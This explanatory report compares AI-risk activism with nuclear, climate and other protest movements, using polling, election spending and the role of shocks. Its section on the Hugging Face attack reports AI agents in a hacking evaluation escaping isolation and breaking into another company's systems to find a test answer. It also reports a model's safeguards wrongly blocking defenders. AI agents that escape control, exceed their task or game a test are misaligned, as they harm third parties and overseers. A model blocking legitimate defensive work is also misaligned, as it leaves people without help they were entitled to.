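| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Limited defences against missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Abolished a class of land-based missiles | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
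| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Would ban all tests | Never came into force |
| New START, 2010 | Limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Bans the weapons for the states that join | In force, without any nuclear-armed state |

New START was the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. The Doomsday Clock, which a group of atomic scientists sets to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe, stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that they moved it to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest it has ever been.

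According to Common Dreams' *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide*, nuclear war was Americans' top concern in 1985 but does not appear on the 2026 list of concerns, even though almost half of Americans think one is likely within ten years. This suggests that AI may not become a leading political issue just because more people think it is dangerous.

### Who deserves the credit?

Wittner, a historian and the movements' strongest advocate, gives them much of the credit for arms control. In a talk summarised by the Wilson Center, he attributed the 1958 testing moratorium and President Kennedy's signing of the 1963 treaty to public pressure. He also argues that the Freeze and Gorbachev left Reagan and his successor little choice but to disarm. His best evidence is testimony from Reagan's officials, which carries weight because politicians seldom admit that protesters influenced them.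 One official recalled that colleagues saw the Freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program".

Wittner sometimes claims too much. He writes that by the early 1990s both superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, which would mean that the Freeze had achieved its aim. The United States did stop testing in 1992, but its navy kept putting new Trident missiles on submarines throughout the decade. Wittner also quotes Gorbachev telling an American newspaper in 1988 that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, but Gorbachev had good reason at the time to flatter the Western public.

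Meyer's *Peace Protest and Policy* (1993) focuses on why these movements appear and disappear. Meyer points out that American nuclear policy stayed fairly stable for four decades while the number of protesters rose and fell enormously. The danger alone cannot explain this pattern, so he also looks to political opportunity. Experts who want restraint usually work inside the system because they expect officials to listen to them. When they start losing the argument there, as they did when Reagan took office, they appeal to the public, and their support lends credibility to activists who were already campaigning.

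Meyer explains decline in a similar way. A government under pressure offers part of what protesters want, such as talks or gentler language. Moderate supporters then think the problem is being dealt with and stop campaigning, so the movement finds it harder to organise just as it is having an effect. This explanation fits 1963 very well and the years after 1983 fairly well. The theory is less useful for prediction, because an opportunity is much easier to recognise once a movement has grown. Meyer advises organisers to keep working through the quiet years and to try far more often than they expect to succeed.

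In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf traced how protest can push a government into negotiations. Campaigners can make leaders fear for their votes, strengthen members of Congress who already want talks, or supply ideas that officials take up. All three happened under Reagan. His national security adviser saw the Freeze campaign as a threat in the 1984 election, and Congress used funding for the MX missile as leverage. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, an idea that already had supporters on the West German left.

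According to History News Network, Reagan recalled that his secretary of state wanted early talks partly because support for disarmament was growing in West Germany and elsewhere in Europe. The talks began while the Freeze was still a collection of local campaigns, so the European protests probably did more than the Freeze to start them.

Sceptics credit leaders and military strength. In their view, the Soviet Union came to terms because it could not afford to keep up with Reagan's build-up. They add that the INF Treaty was possible only because NATO ignored the protesters and deployed its missiles. Without those missiles, the West would have had nothing to trade. A freeze agreed in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe in place. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) argues that Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons long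 before the protests against him.

*Peace through strength* (Peterson, 2011) finds the existing accounts unbalanced, because historians of Reagan play down the political threat he faced in 1982 and 1983, while former members have written much of the Freeze's history. The timing supports part of each account. Reagan softened his public language within weeks of the freeze resolution, very probably because of the movement, and his own staff described the pressure. The INF Treaty came four years after the protests peaked, and it depended on a Soviet leader willing to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did. Protest helped bring about the American offer in 1981, but Gorbachev's arrival best explains why Moscow accepted it.

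*Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly puts protest's influence at 20 to 40% for Reagan's change of direction and 5 to 15% for the treaties that came later. These are one person's guesses, but they summarise the evidence reasonably well. The case for the movement's influence is stronger for the 1963 treaty, which banned only the tests that spread fallout over the public. Public pressure was not the only cause, because the limits of verification also explain that choice and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders.

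### What AI campaigners take from this history

The Nation makes the fullest case for copying the Freeze. It argues that a small group of technical experts dominates decisions about AI, as a "nuclear priesthood" once dominated decisions about weapons. A clear demand, it argues, would let ordinary people take part without understanding the mathematics. It also notes that American and Soviet arsenals later shrank by more than 80%, far more than a freeze would have achieved, and suggests that an AI treaty may be more realistic than it looks.

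In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, the conservative writer Rothman (2026) ridicules the choice of the Freeze as a model for AI risk advocacy. He quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the Freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". People who think Reagan's arms build-up won the Cold War will see little to copy in a movement that opposed the build-up.

Stop the AI Race follows Forsberg most closely, because it asks two rival governments to stop together. enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race* reports that Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the campaign's November rally in San Francisco, defended this approach by saying that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. Irreplaceable also uses the word "freeze", but it makes a different argument, setting ordinary people against "big tech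 CEOs". A bilateral demand answers the objection that a pause would hand victory to a rival, but it depends on the rival's consent, which a campaign in San Francisco cannot secure.

Forsberg chose a complete freeze partly because it would be easier to check. In her Scientific American article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, she argued that satellites and inspectors could verify a total halt to testing, production and deployment. If all production has to stop, any new missile is a violation, so nobody needs to agree on how many are allowed. Supporters of a full pause on AI training can make the same argument against complicated limits. Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for an AI treaty with inspections modelled on nuclear agreements, according to Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026). But AI may be harder to inspect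 than missiles.

The test-ban campaign is the better precedent for scientists as messengers. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues from the atomic bomb project that scientists have great influence and therefore a moral duty to use it. Meyer, however, thinks a Nobel laureate's name carried more weight in the early 1960s, and that support from one American party now tends to produce opposition from the other. The scientists in St. Louis also gave parents measurements from their own children's teeth, which was more persuasive than signing an appeal. Tests that detect AI systems deceiving people or escaping controls are the nearest equivalent, but they don't measure anything in the lives of the people campaigners need to reach.

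Governments agreed to the 1963 test ban because of fallout, not because of the warning of human extinction in Russell and Einstein's manifesto. Fallout was already reaching every household, and governments could stop it without giving up a single weapon. AI campaigners who focus only on extinction are asking for something harder to win than the test ban. Those who start with present harms may win a limited measure sooner, but then find, as SANE did, that many of their supporters think the job is done.

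The Freeze also had allies that the AI risk movement still lacks. Before its largest rally, it had the support of churches, unions, two prominent senators and a network of existing peace groups. *Efficacy of AI Activism* cites the shortage of powerful allies for a pause as a main reason for pessimism about AI protests, and suggests that for now they can do more to raise awareness than to bring about a pause. If that is right, marches of only a few hundred people are less of a problem for the movement than the small number of large organisations willing to join it.

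## How do the politics of AI differ from those of climate and nuclear weapons?

AI campaigners have far fewer organisations to restrain than climate campaigners do, and American Republicans and Democrats disagree less about AI than about climate. However, a country that held back its own AI companies could lose ground to its rivals, and powerful AI has no cheap substitute of the kind that now exists for coal.

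| | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors to restrain | Billions of emitters, in every country | Nine governments | A handful of leading companies and perhaps a dozen or two governments |
| Who gains from carrying on | Fuel producers and almost everyone who uses cheap energy | Governments that want a deterrent; weapons makers | AI companies and investors, people who use AI, governments that want an economic or military lead |
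| Visible harm | Rising temperatures, heatwaves, floods | Two destroyed cities; fallout from tests | Hacks and noisy data centres, but no disaster close to extinction |
| Speed | Decades | Hours, once a war starts | Unknown; estimates run from a few years to never |
| Checking compliance | Fuel records and satellites give good estimates of emissions | Satellites and inspectors can count missiles | Inspectors could find large data centres, but would struggle to see what companies train in them |
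| Acting alone | Each country's cuts help a little, whatever others do | A country can disarm alone but gives up its deterrent | A country can slow its own companies, but one uncontrolled system built elsewhere could be enough for disaster |

The number of actors, the benefits they would give up and whether they can act alone matter most, because these factors determine whom a movement has to persuade.

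### Few companies, large promises

AI may be more tractable than climate change because so few companies and states matter, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change. A law that bound a few American companies would cover much of the world's most advanced AI development, but no single law could cover the world's cars, farms and power stations. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* adds that ending emissions means spending many trillions of dollars to rebuild much of the economy, while AI safety measures will probably cost a trivial amount by comparison.

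This advantage may not last. The climate veteran's essay quotes researchers at GovAI, a research group on AI policy, who argue that it becomes harder to control which systems get built as the number of developers grows. The low cost also applies more to safety measures than to a pause, which would delay AI's benefits.

The same essay argues that those benefits make it much harder to win support for restraint on AI than it ever was for climate, because nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. This underrates fossil fuels, which heat homes and move food. People resist losing what they already have, whereas AI's largest benefits are still promises. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 57% of Americans surveyed expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 17% expected it to be good for the country overall. Hopes for medicine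 have not stopped people from wanting restraint, though they may limit how much restraint people will accept. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, partly because of expected medical breakthroughs.

Falling solar prices also helped climate campaigners. By the time Second Thoughts made its comparison, solar panels cost about 1/400 of their 1975 price, and solar power was cheaper than coal. Even a company that doesn't care about the climate can now have a commercial reason to stop burning coal. Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI in this way, and suggests limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as a closer model. Customers do want AI systems that follow instructions, which gives companies some reason to work on safety but no reason to stop building more powerful systems.

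### Acting alone

If Britain cuts its emissions, the planet warms slightly less even if no other country cuts its own. If only one country paused AI, the worst outcome could still happen, which is why several campaign groups ask for a treaty. President Trump uses the threat of Chinese competition to argue against any slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

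Climate campaigners once thought China would never cooperate. It refused binding targets for years and contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. It now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined, according to the climate veteran's essay, which warns AI campaigners against treating China as a permanent adversary. But China earns money from solar panels, and a limit on AI would give it nothing to sell. Its shift on climate shows that a reluctant government can change course when its interests change, but gives less reason to expect it to accept an AI treaty.

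Any treaty would need an agreed measure of what states had promised to limit. Scientists can measure global warming objectively, but not yet AI capabilities. Second Thoughts points out that this also makes progress hard to celebrate. Climate campaigners can point to a new wind farm, but success for AI campaigners may look like another year in which nothing happened.

### What the two industries told the public

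Fossil fuel companies understood global warming well and paid to make others doubt it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared predictions that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83% of the predictions were accurate, about as good as those of independent scientists, and on average they forecast 0.2°C of warming per decade. Meanwhile, Exxon's executives told the public that climate models were too uncertain to act on.

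Oreskes and her fellow historian Erik Conway described the wider campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). A few prominent American physicists, several of whom had worked on Cold War weapons, disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, CFCs and then carbon dioxide. Three of them founded an institute in 1984 to defend Reagan's missile shield, which later turned to global warming. Oreskes and Conway think these physicists acted mainly out of hostility to government regulation, but industries found their work useful and helped pay for some of it.

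AI companies have been much more open about the danger. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Campaigners therefore don't need leaked documents to show that the industry sees a risk. But people can discount a warning from someone selling the product. According to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, about half of Americans think AI executives sincerely believe their warnings about extinction, while 26% call them marketing.

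Felix de Simone of PauseAI US compares AI companies with Exxon. He told Transformer that some people in AI safety wrongly divide the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", when all are in the same race. Unlike the leaders of AI companies, Exxon's leaders cast doubt on a danger that their own staff had measured, so the comparison fails on honesty about the science. It is more apt for conduct, since both industries kept expanding the activity their experts had warned about.

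The same is true of political spending. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) traced $125 million in donations to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political funds that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, one of the network's strategists says it wants a single national framework. In practice, it favours light federal regulation and fights the stricter laws that some states have passed.

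Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in 2026. It spent $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June even though a rival group, Public First, spent $15 million supporting him. Public First wants stricter regulation, and Anthropic is one of its largest donors. The table gives the two groups' results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published soon after the November elections.

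| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to its campaign against Bores that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Some politicians the network helped later disagreed with it. It supported Byron Donalds with more than $2 million of advertising in Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules.

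Oil companies have split over regulation too. BP and ConocoPhillips joined a coalition in 2007 that asked Congress to limit emissions, then left it in early 2010 as the legislation stalled. AI companies could also stop supporting regulation once a specific bill threatens their business. Exxon said for years that it supported a carbon tax, but in 2021 undercover campaigners recorded one of its lobbyists saying that the tax would never happen and that supporting it was a useful talking point. Exxon disowned his remarks. A company that supports a global AI slowdown may be sincere, but it gives up nothing until governments agree to one. So far, governments have settled for less than that. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the safety principles six technology companies accepted at the White House in September 2026 state no consequences for a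 company that ignores them.

Opponents of regulation need only a minority in the Senate to block it. Most American laws require 60 of 100 votes there, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the elections. The climate bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2009 never came to a vote in the Senate.

### How climate became a party issue in the United States

Climate change became a Democratic cause only over time. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers when Gallup asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun. Their answers diverged in Gallup's later polls.

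| Say the effects of global warming have already begun | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 60% | about 49% | 11 points |
| 2010 | about 70% | about 29% | 41 points |
| 2018 | 82% | 34% | 48 points |

Most of the change between 2001 and 2010 came from Republicans becoming more doubtful, even as the IPCC became more certain. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analysed these polls in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming* (2011) and found that Democrats with more education were more concerned about warming, while among Republicans the link was weaker or ran the other way. A lack of information therefore cannot explain the split.

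One explanation is that organised groups spread doubt. Peter Jacques, Dunlap and Mark Freeman (2008) examined 141 English-language books that disputed environmental problems, and linked 92% of them to conservative think tanks. A second explanation is that voters take cues from politicians, though researchers disagree about whose cues mattered. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), found that news coverage of climate featured Democratic politicians much more than Republican sceptics. They think many Republicans became sceptical in reaction to Democrats such as Al Gore.

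People may also deny a problem because they dislike the remedy. In an experiment for *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay asked Republicans whether they accepted a forecast of rising temperatures. Among those who had read about a free-market response to climate change, 55% accepted it, compared with 22% of those who had read about government regulation.

These explanations fit together. The 1997 Kyoto treaty turned a scientific question into a dispute about regulation and energy prices, which gave industry a reason to spend money and politicians a reason to take sides. The shift took years, and in 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, still wanted a limit on emissions. Two years later Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who accepted the science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin. He blamed the loss on his climate position,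 though he had angered conservatives on other issues too.

### What Americans want done about AI

Republicans and Democrats were further apart on AI in 2026 than a few years earlier, but majorities of both wanted more regulation. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports polling done for Politico by a London research firm also called Public First. The polling gives separate figures for people who voted for Kamala Harris and for Trump in 2024, whom the table counts as Democrats and Republicans. The table also includes results from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

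| Poll, 2026 | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Politico, September | Pause AI development to reduce risks | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |
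| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

These gaps are wider than the one Gallup found on global warming in 2001 and much narrower than the one it found in 2010, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

Support falls as the proposed measure gets stronger. In the Annenberg poll, 65% of all respondents thought the government had done too little. In September, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI down would be good and 13% that it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% opposed it, with Trump voters split 44 to 40. The question asked people to choose between pausing to reduce risks and continuing because of AI's benefits, but did not mention China. Asked in a different question to weigh safety against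 staying ahead of other countries, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. But CBS found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many Americans seem to want both safety and a lead over China, and a campaign for a pause would force them to choose.

Since 2023, Republicans have gone from being more worried about AI than Democrats to slightly less worried. In May 2023, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters thought AI threatened civilisation, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider. Two months later, three in four supporters of each party thought AI could eventually threaten human existence (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)). *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that by April 2025 Democrats were slightly more worried, at 60% to 53%, and that 66% of Democrats and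 54% of Republicans favoured strict regulation. Republicans moved away from regulation on climate, but these figures and those from October 2026 (80% and 61%) suggest that both parties have moved towards it on AI, with Democrats moving faster.

Leading politicians are starting to take sides on AI in ways that resemble climate politics. Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", a word he has also used for climate change. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that technology donors gave mainly to Republicans in 2026, while Democrats won races in Texas and Ohio after campaigning against data centres. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, Democrats could turn Republican voters against AI regulation just by making it their issue. That had not happened by autumn 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans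 and 39% neither.

Democrats and Republicans agree least about AI where it overlaps with climate. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. But Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites another Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats and only four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

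### How much the issue matters to voters

Many people who want AI regulated do not base their vote on it. In CNN's exit poll of midterm voters, 39% named the economy as their top concern, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Health care, foreign policy and crime made up the rest, so either the poll did not offer AI as an answer or almost nobody chose it.

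Data centres did better as an election issue. More than half of voters called them a major factor in their choice (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)), though about nine in ten said the same of the cost of living and of government corruption in the CBS News (2026) exit poll. Voters in 43 cities also approved limits on building them. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area, although only 43% of Republican voters had told Reuters/Ipsos that they wanted limits on construction in general.

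Fear of losing control of AI is widespread but has not grown. In October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025, even though the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation happened in between. Far more voters, 84%, saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration.

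## Do accidents and shocks create movements?

Many people who worry about AI have hoped that a serious but survivable accident, which they call a "warning shot", would rouse the public before a worse one happened. The rival view is that shocks mainly help movements that already exist, because somebody has to explain what went wrong, call a meeting and have a demand ready while people are still paying attention.

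A trigger event need not involve an accident. Segregation was already long established when police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat. Local activists had already discussed a bus boycott, and they started one within days of her arrest.

### Three nuclear accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Countries responded to these accidents very differently.

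| Accident | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | United States | Activists had occupied reactor sites; orders for new reactors had already collapsed | At least 65,000 people marched in Washington within six weeks; most reactors kept running |
| Three Mile Island | Sweden | An anti-nuclear party had led the government | After a 1980 referendum, parliament set a 2010 deadline for closing all reactors, then abandoned it |
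| Chernobyl | Italy | A few reactors; protests at planned sites | Voters turned against nuclear power in 1987 referendums; the last reactors closed in 1990 |
| Fukushima | Germany | Mass protests since the 1970s; a phase-out law, recently weakened | Eight reactors closed that year and the last three in 2023 |
| Fukushima | France | Nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of electricity | The Socialists promised to cut that share to half; a later government dropped the target |
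| Fukushima | Japan | Local opposition, few national protests | Tens of thousands protested in 2012, when two reactors restarted; restarts under stricter safety rules began in 2015 |

German campaigners had already organised protests when two of these accidents happened. Three days before Three Mile Island, protesters set out for Hanover from Gorleben, where the government planned a nuclear waste centre. About 100,000 people gathered when the march reached Hanover, three days after the accident. On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, some 60,000 people formed a human chain from a reactor to Stuttgart. Organisers had planned the chain weeks earlier.

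The German movement against nuclear power took off in 1975, when farmers, winegrowers and students occupied a reactor site at Wyhl. It helped to create the Green party, which entered parliament in 1983 and was in government when the phase-out became law in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed course within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Later that month the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had run for almost six decades. The accident thus led the government to restore a phase-out that campaigners had already won.

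French campaigners also mobilised early, but that was not enough to make France abandon nuclear power. In 1977 tens of thousands marched on a reactor site at Creys-Malville, where a police grenade killed one of them. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. West German opponents could use courts and state governments to delay reactors, while the centralised French state gave its opponents few ways to do so. By 2011 France also had much more to lose from abandoning nuclear power than Germany, which got less than a quarter of its electricity from it.

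Accidents can lead to mass mobilisation even without a strong existing movement. Japan's protests of 2012 grew from a weak national movement, as did the huge petition that followed the Lucky Dragon accident of 1954. In both cases the danger had reached people's own towns or food.

### Genetically modified crops

European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops succeeded although eating the crops had harmed nobody. Environmental groups and Green politicians had questioned genetic engineering since the 1980s, when most people had never heard of it. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef. GM crops reached European shops that year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep.

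Mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep had nothing to do with GM food, but they made people uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing to nature. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

Campaigners were ready to use this unease. They dressed as superheroes to take over offices of Monsanto, the leading GM company, handed out leaflets at supermarkets and destroyed trial crops. From 1997 several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. By spring 1999 the large supermarket chains were removing GM ingredients from their products, and that June the EU halted new approvals for several years.

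These protests were small, which should encourage AI campaigners. But opponents of GM crops had allies in several governments, which could act without a treaty, and shoppers gave up almost nothing by buying ordinary food. The campaigners' influence is also hard to separate from that of a food scare that would have frightened people anyway.

### How long extreme weather changes minds

Climate campaigners have had many more shocks to work with. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on whether the weather people experience affects their views on climate change, and found mixed evidence with some support for a weak effect. *Extreme weather events and climate change concern* (Konisky and colleagues, 2016) matched American survey answers to local storms, floods and heatwaves. People who had recently been through such events were slightly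 more concerned about climate change, but events further in the past made no difference.

Larger effects seem to be very local. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020), Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found that support for costly environmental measures in Californian votes rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 km of a recent wildfire, but hardly at all beyond 15 km. The increase was mainly in Democratic areas, so even a nearby fire did little to persuade people whose party doubted the problem.

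### Crisis, movement and ideas

In *The disruption nexus*, the writer Roman Krznaric says he used to believe that enough climate disasters in quick succession, such as hurricanes hitting Shanghai and New York in the same week, might wake people up. He now thinks that a crisis short of war, revolution or great disaster is most likely to bring rapid change when it coincides with a disruptive movement and new ideas. British campaigners had spent decades holding meetings and distributing pamphlets against slavery when more than 20,000 enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica in 1831. Parliament passed the abolition act two years later.

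Krznaric argues that an ingredient was missing after the 2008 financial crash because the Occupy movement had no agreed alternative to offer, and the banks got their bailouts. The example is weak because Occupy began in 2011, after governments had rescued the banks. He admits that all three ingredients may still fail against entrenched power, and that a crisis can help the wrong side, as the Depression helped fascists. But he mostly chose cases that fit, so we can't tell from them how often the combination works.

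His account of the Dutch floods of 1953, which killed almost 2,000 people, may be more useful to people working on AI policy. The government responded with enormous sea defences. It did this without needing pressure from a mass movement, but it needed the designs that engineers had already prepared.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls* (March 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht warned against relying on shocks. He expected near-misses to attract little political attention. People might also fail to notice AI's part in a disaster, because a cyberattack planned with AI looks much like any other and tracing a pandemic's origin may take years. Job losses might build up too slowly to cause a shock.

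Even a shock that people did notice could raise the wrong issue. A scandal over faked videos might lead to rules on them, while a wave of redundancies would bring in unions and employers rather than AI safety experts. Leicht thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians will have taken their positions before the next one. He advises campaigners to ally with groups concerned about other harms and to get better at tracing harm back to AI.

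### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answer to a test puzzle. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the company did not notice for days. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, called the incident the kind of "warning shot" that AI safety advocates had long worried about. Social media users named the day of the attack "Skynet Day", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Cybersecurity experts suggested that human error had played a part, because OpenAI had apparently not isolated its test properly (The Indian Express, *‘Unprecedented event’*).

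The best-organised response came from companies that wanted AI to spread faster. By the end of July dozens of them, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, had formed an alliance to develop open-source AI for cyber defence. Many also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban openly released models, which anyone can download and modify. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met lawmakers and led his own march in San Francisco. "It's not time to slow down but to accelerate!" he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents*. He could cite the experience of his engineers, who had used an open Chinese model to fight off the attack after the safeguards in Anthropic's model wrongly flagged their request as a hacking attempt.

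Leicht was right that a shock could raise a different issue from the one safety campaigners cared about, and the companies that took advantage already had money and access to politicians. He was less right about attention, because the attack made news around the world and people knew within two weeks that AI agents had carried it out. But they knew because OpenAI said so, and a criminal who used AI would have no reason to confess.

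Campaigners for a slowdown also reacted, on a smaller scale. PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled. In August, protesters in "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop (2026), in *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*).

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate veteran, describes a familiar pattern in the response to the Hugging Face attack. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022, people were shocked, other explanations appeared and the news moved on. After the attack, one such explanation was that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agents' safeguards for the test. The essay uses Krznaric's theory to conclude that AI governance has plenty of policy ideas but lacks a broad movement to keep up the pressure.

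### After Coxon's resignation

News of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September spread further online than a protest group could normally hope for. His post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger's public support added to the controversy because he still worked at Anthropic and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Millions of people discovered p(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, which AI researchers had discussed among themselves for years.

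Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as a marketing trick weeks before Anthropic sold its shares to the public. Others took it as seriously as they would a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety that the next model had a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups jumped again.

Few of those who read the warning protested. Dozens of people marched from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's and then to city hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency (Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”*). At November's rally in the same city, Berkeley student Katia Bravo compared the movement's reach so far to a whisper, but said that many people whispering together would make a lot of noise (Zougla's *Διαδήλωση έξω από τα γραφεία της OpenAI* (2026)). The London march a week later was not clearly larger than the one in February.

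### Did opinion or law change?

Concern was already widespread before July. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In a separate survey that spring, two fears about AI, harm to politics and harm to the economy, ranked among Americans' top ten for the first time (Marketplace, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, 2026).

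Polls taken only after the two events probably overstate the events' influence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March, and voters' fear of losing control of AI had not grown since 2025. Even after the July attack, 52% told Quinnipiac that they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

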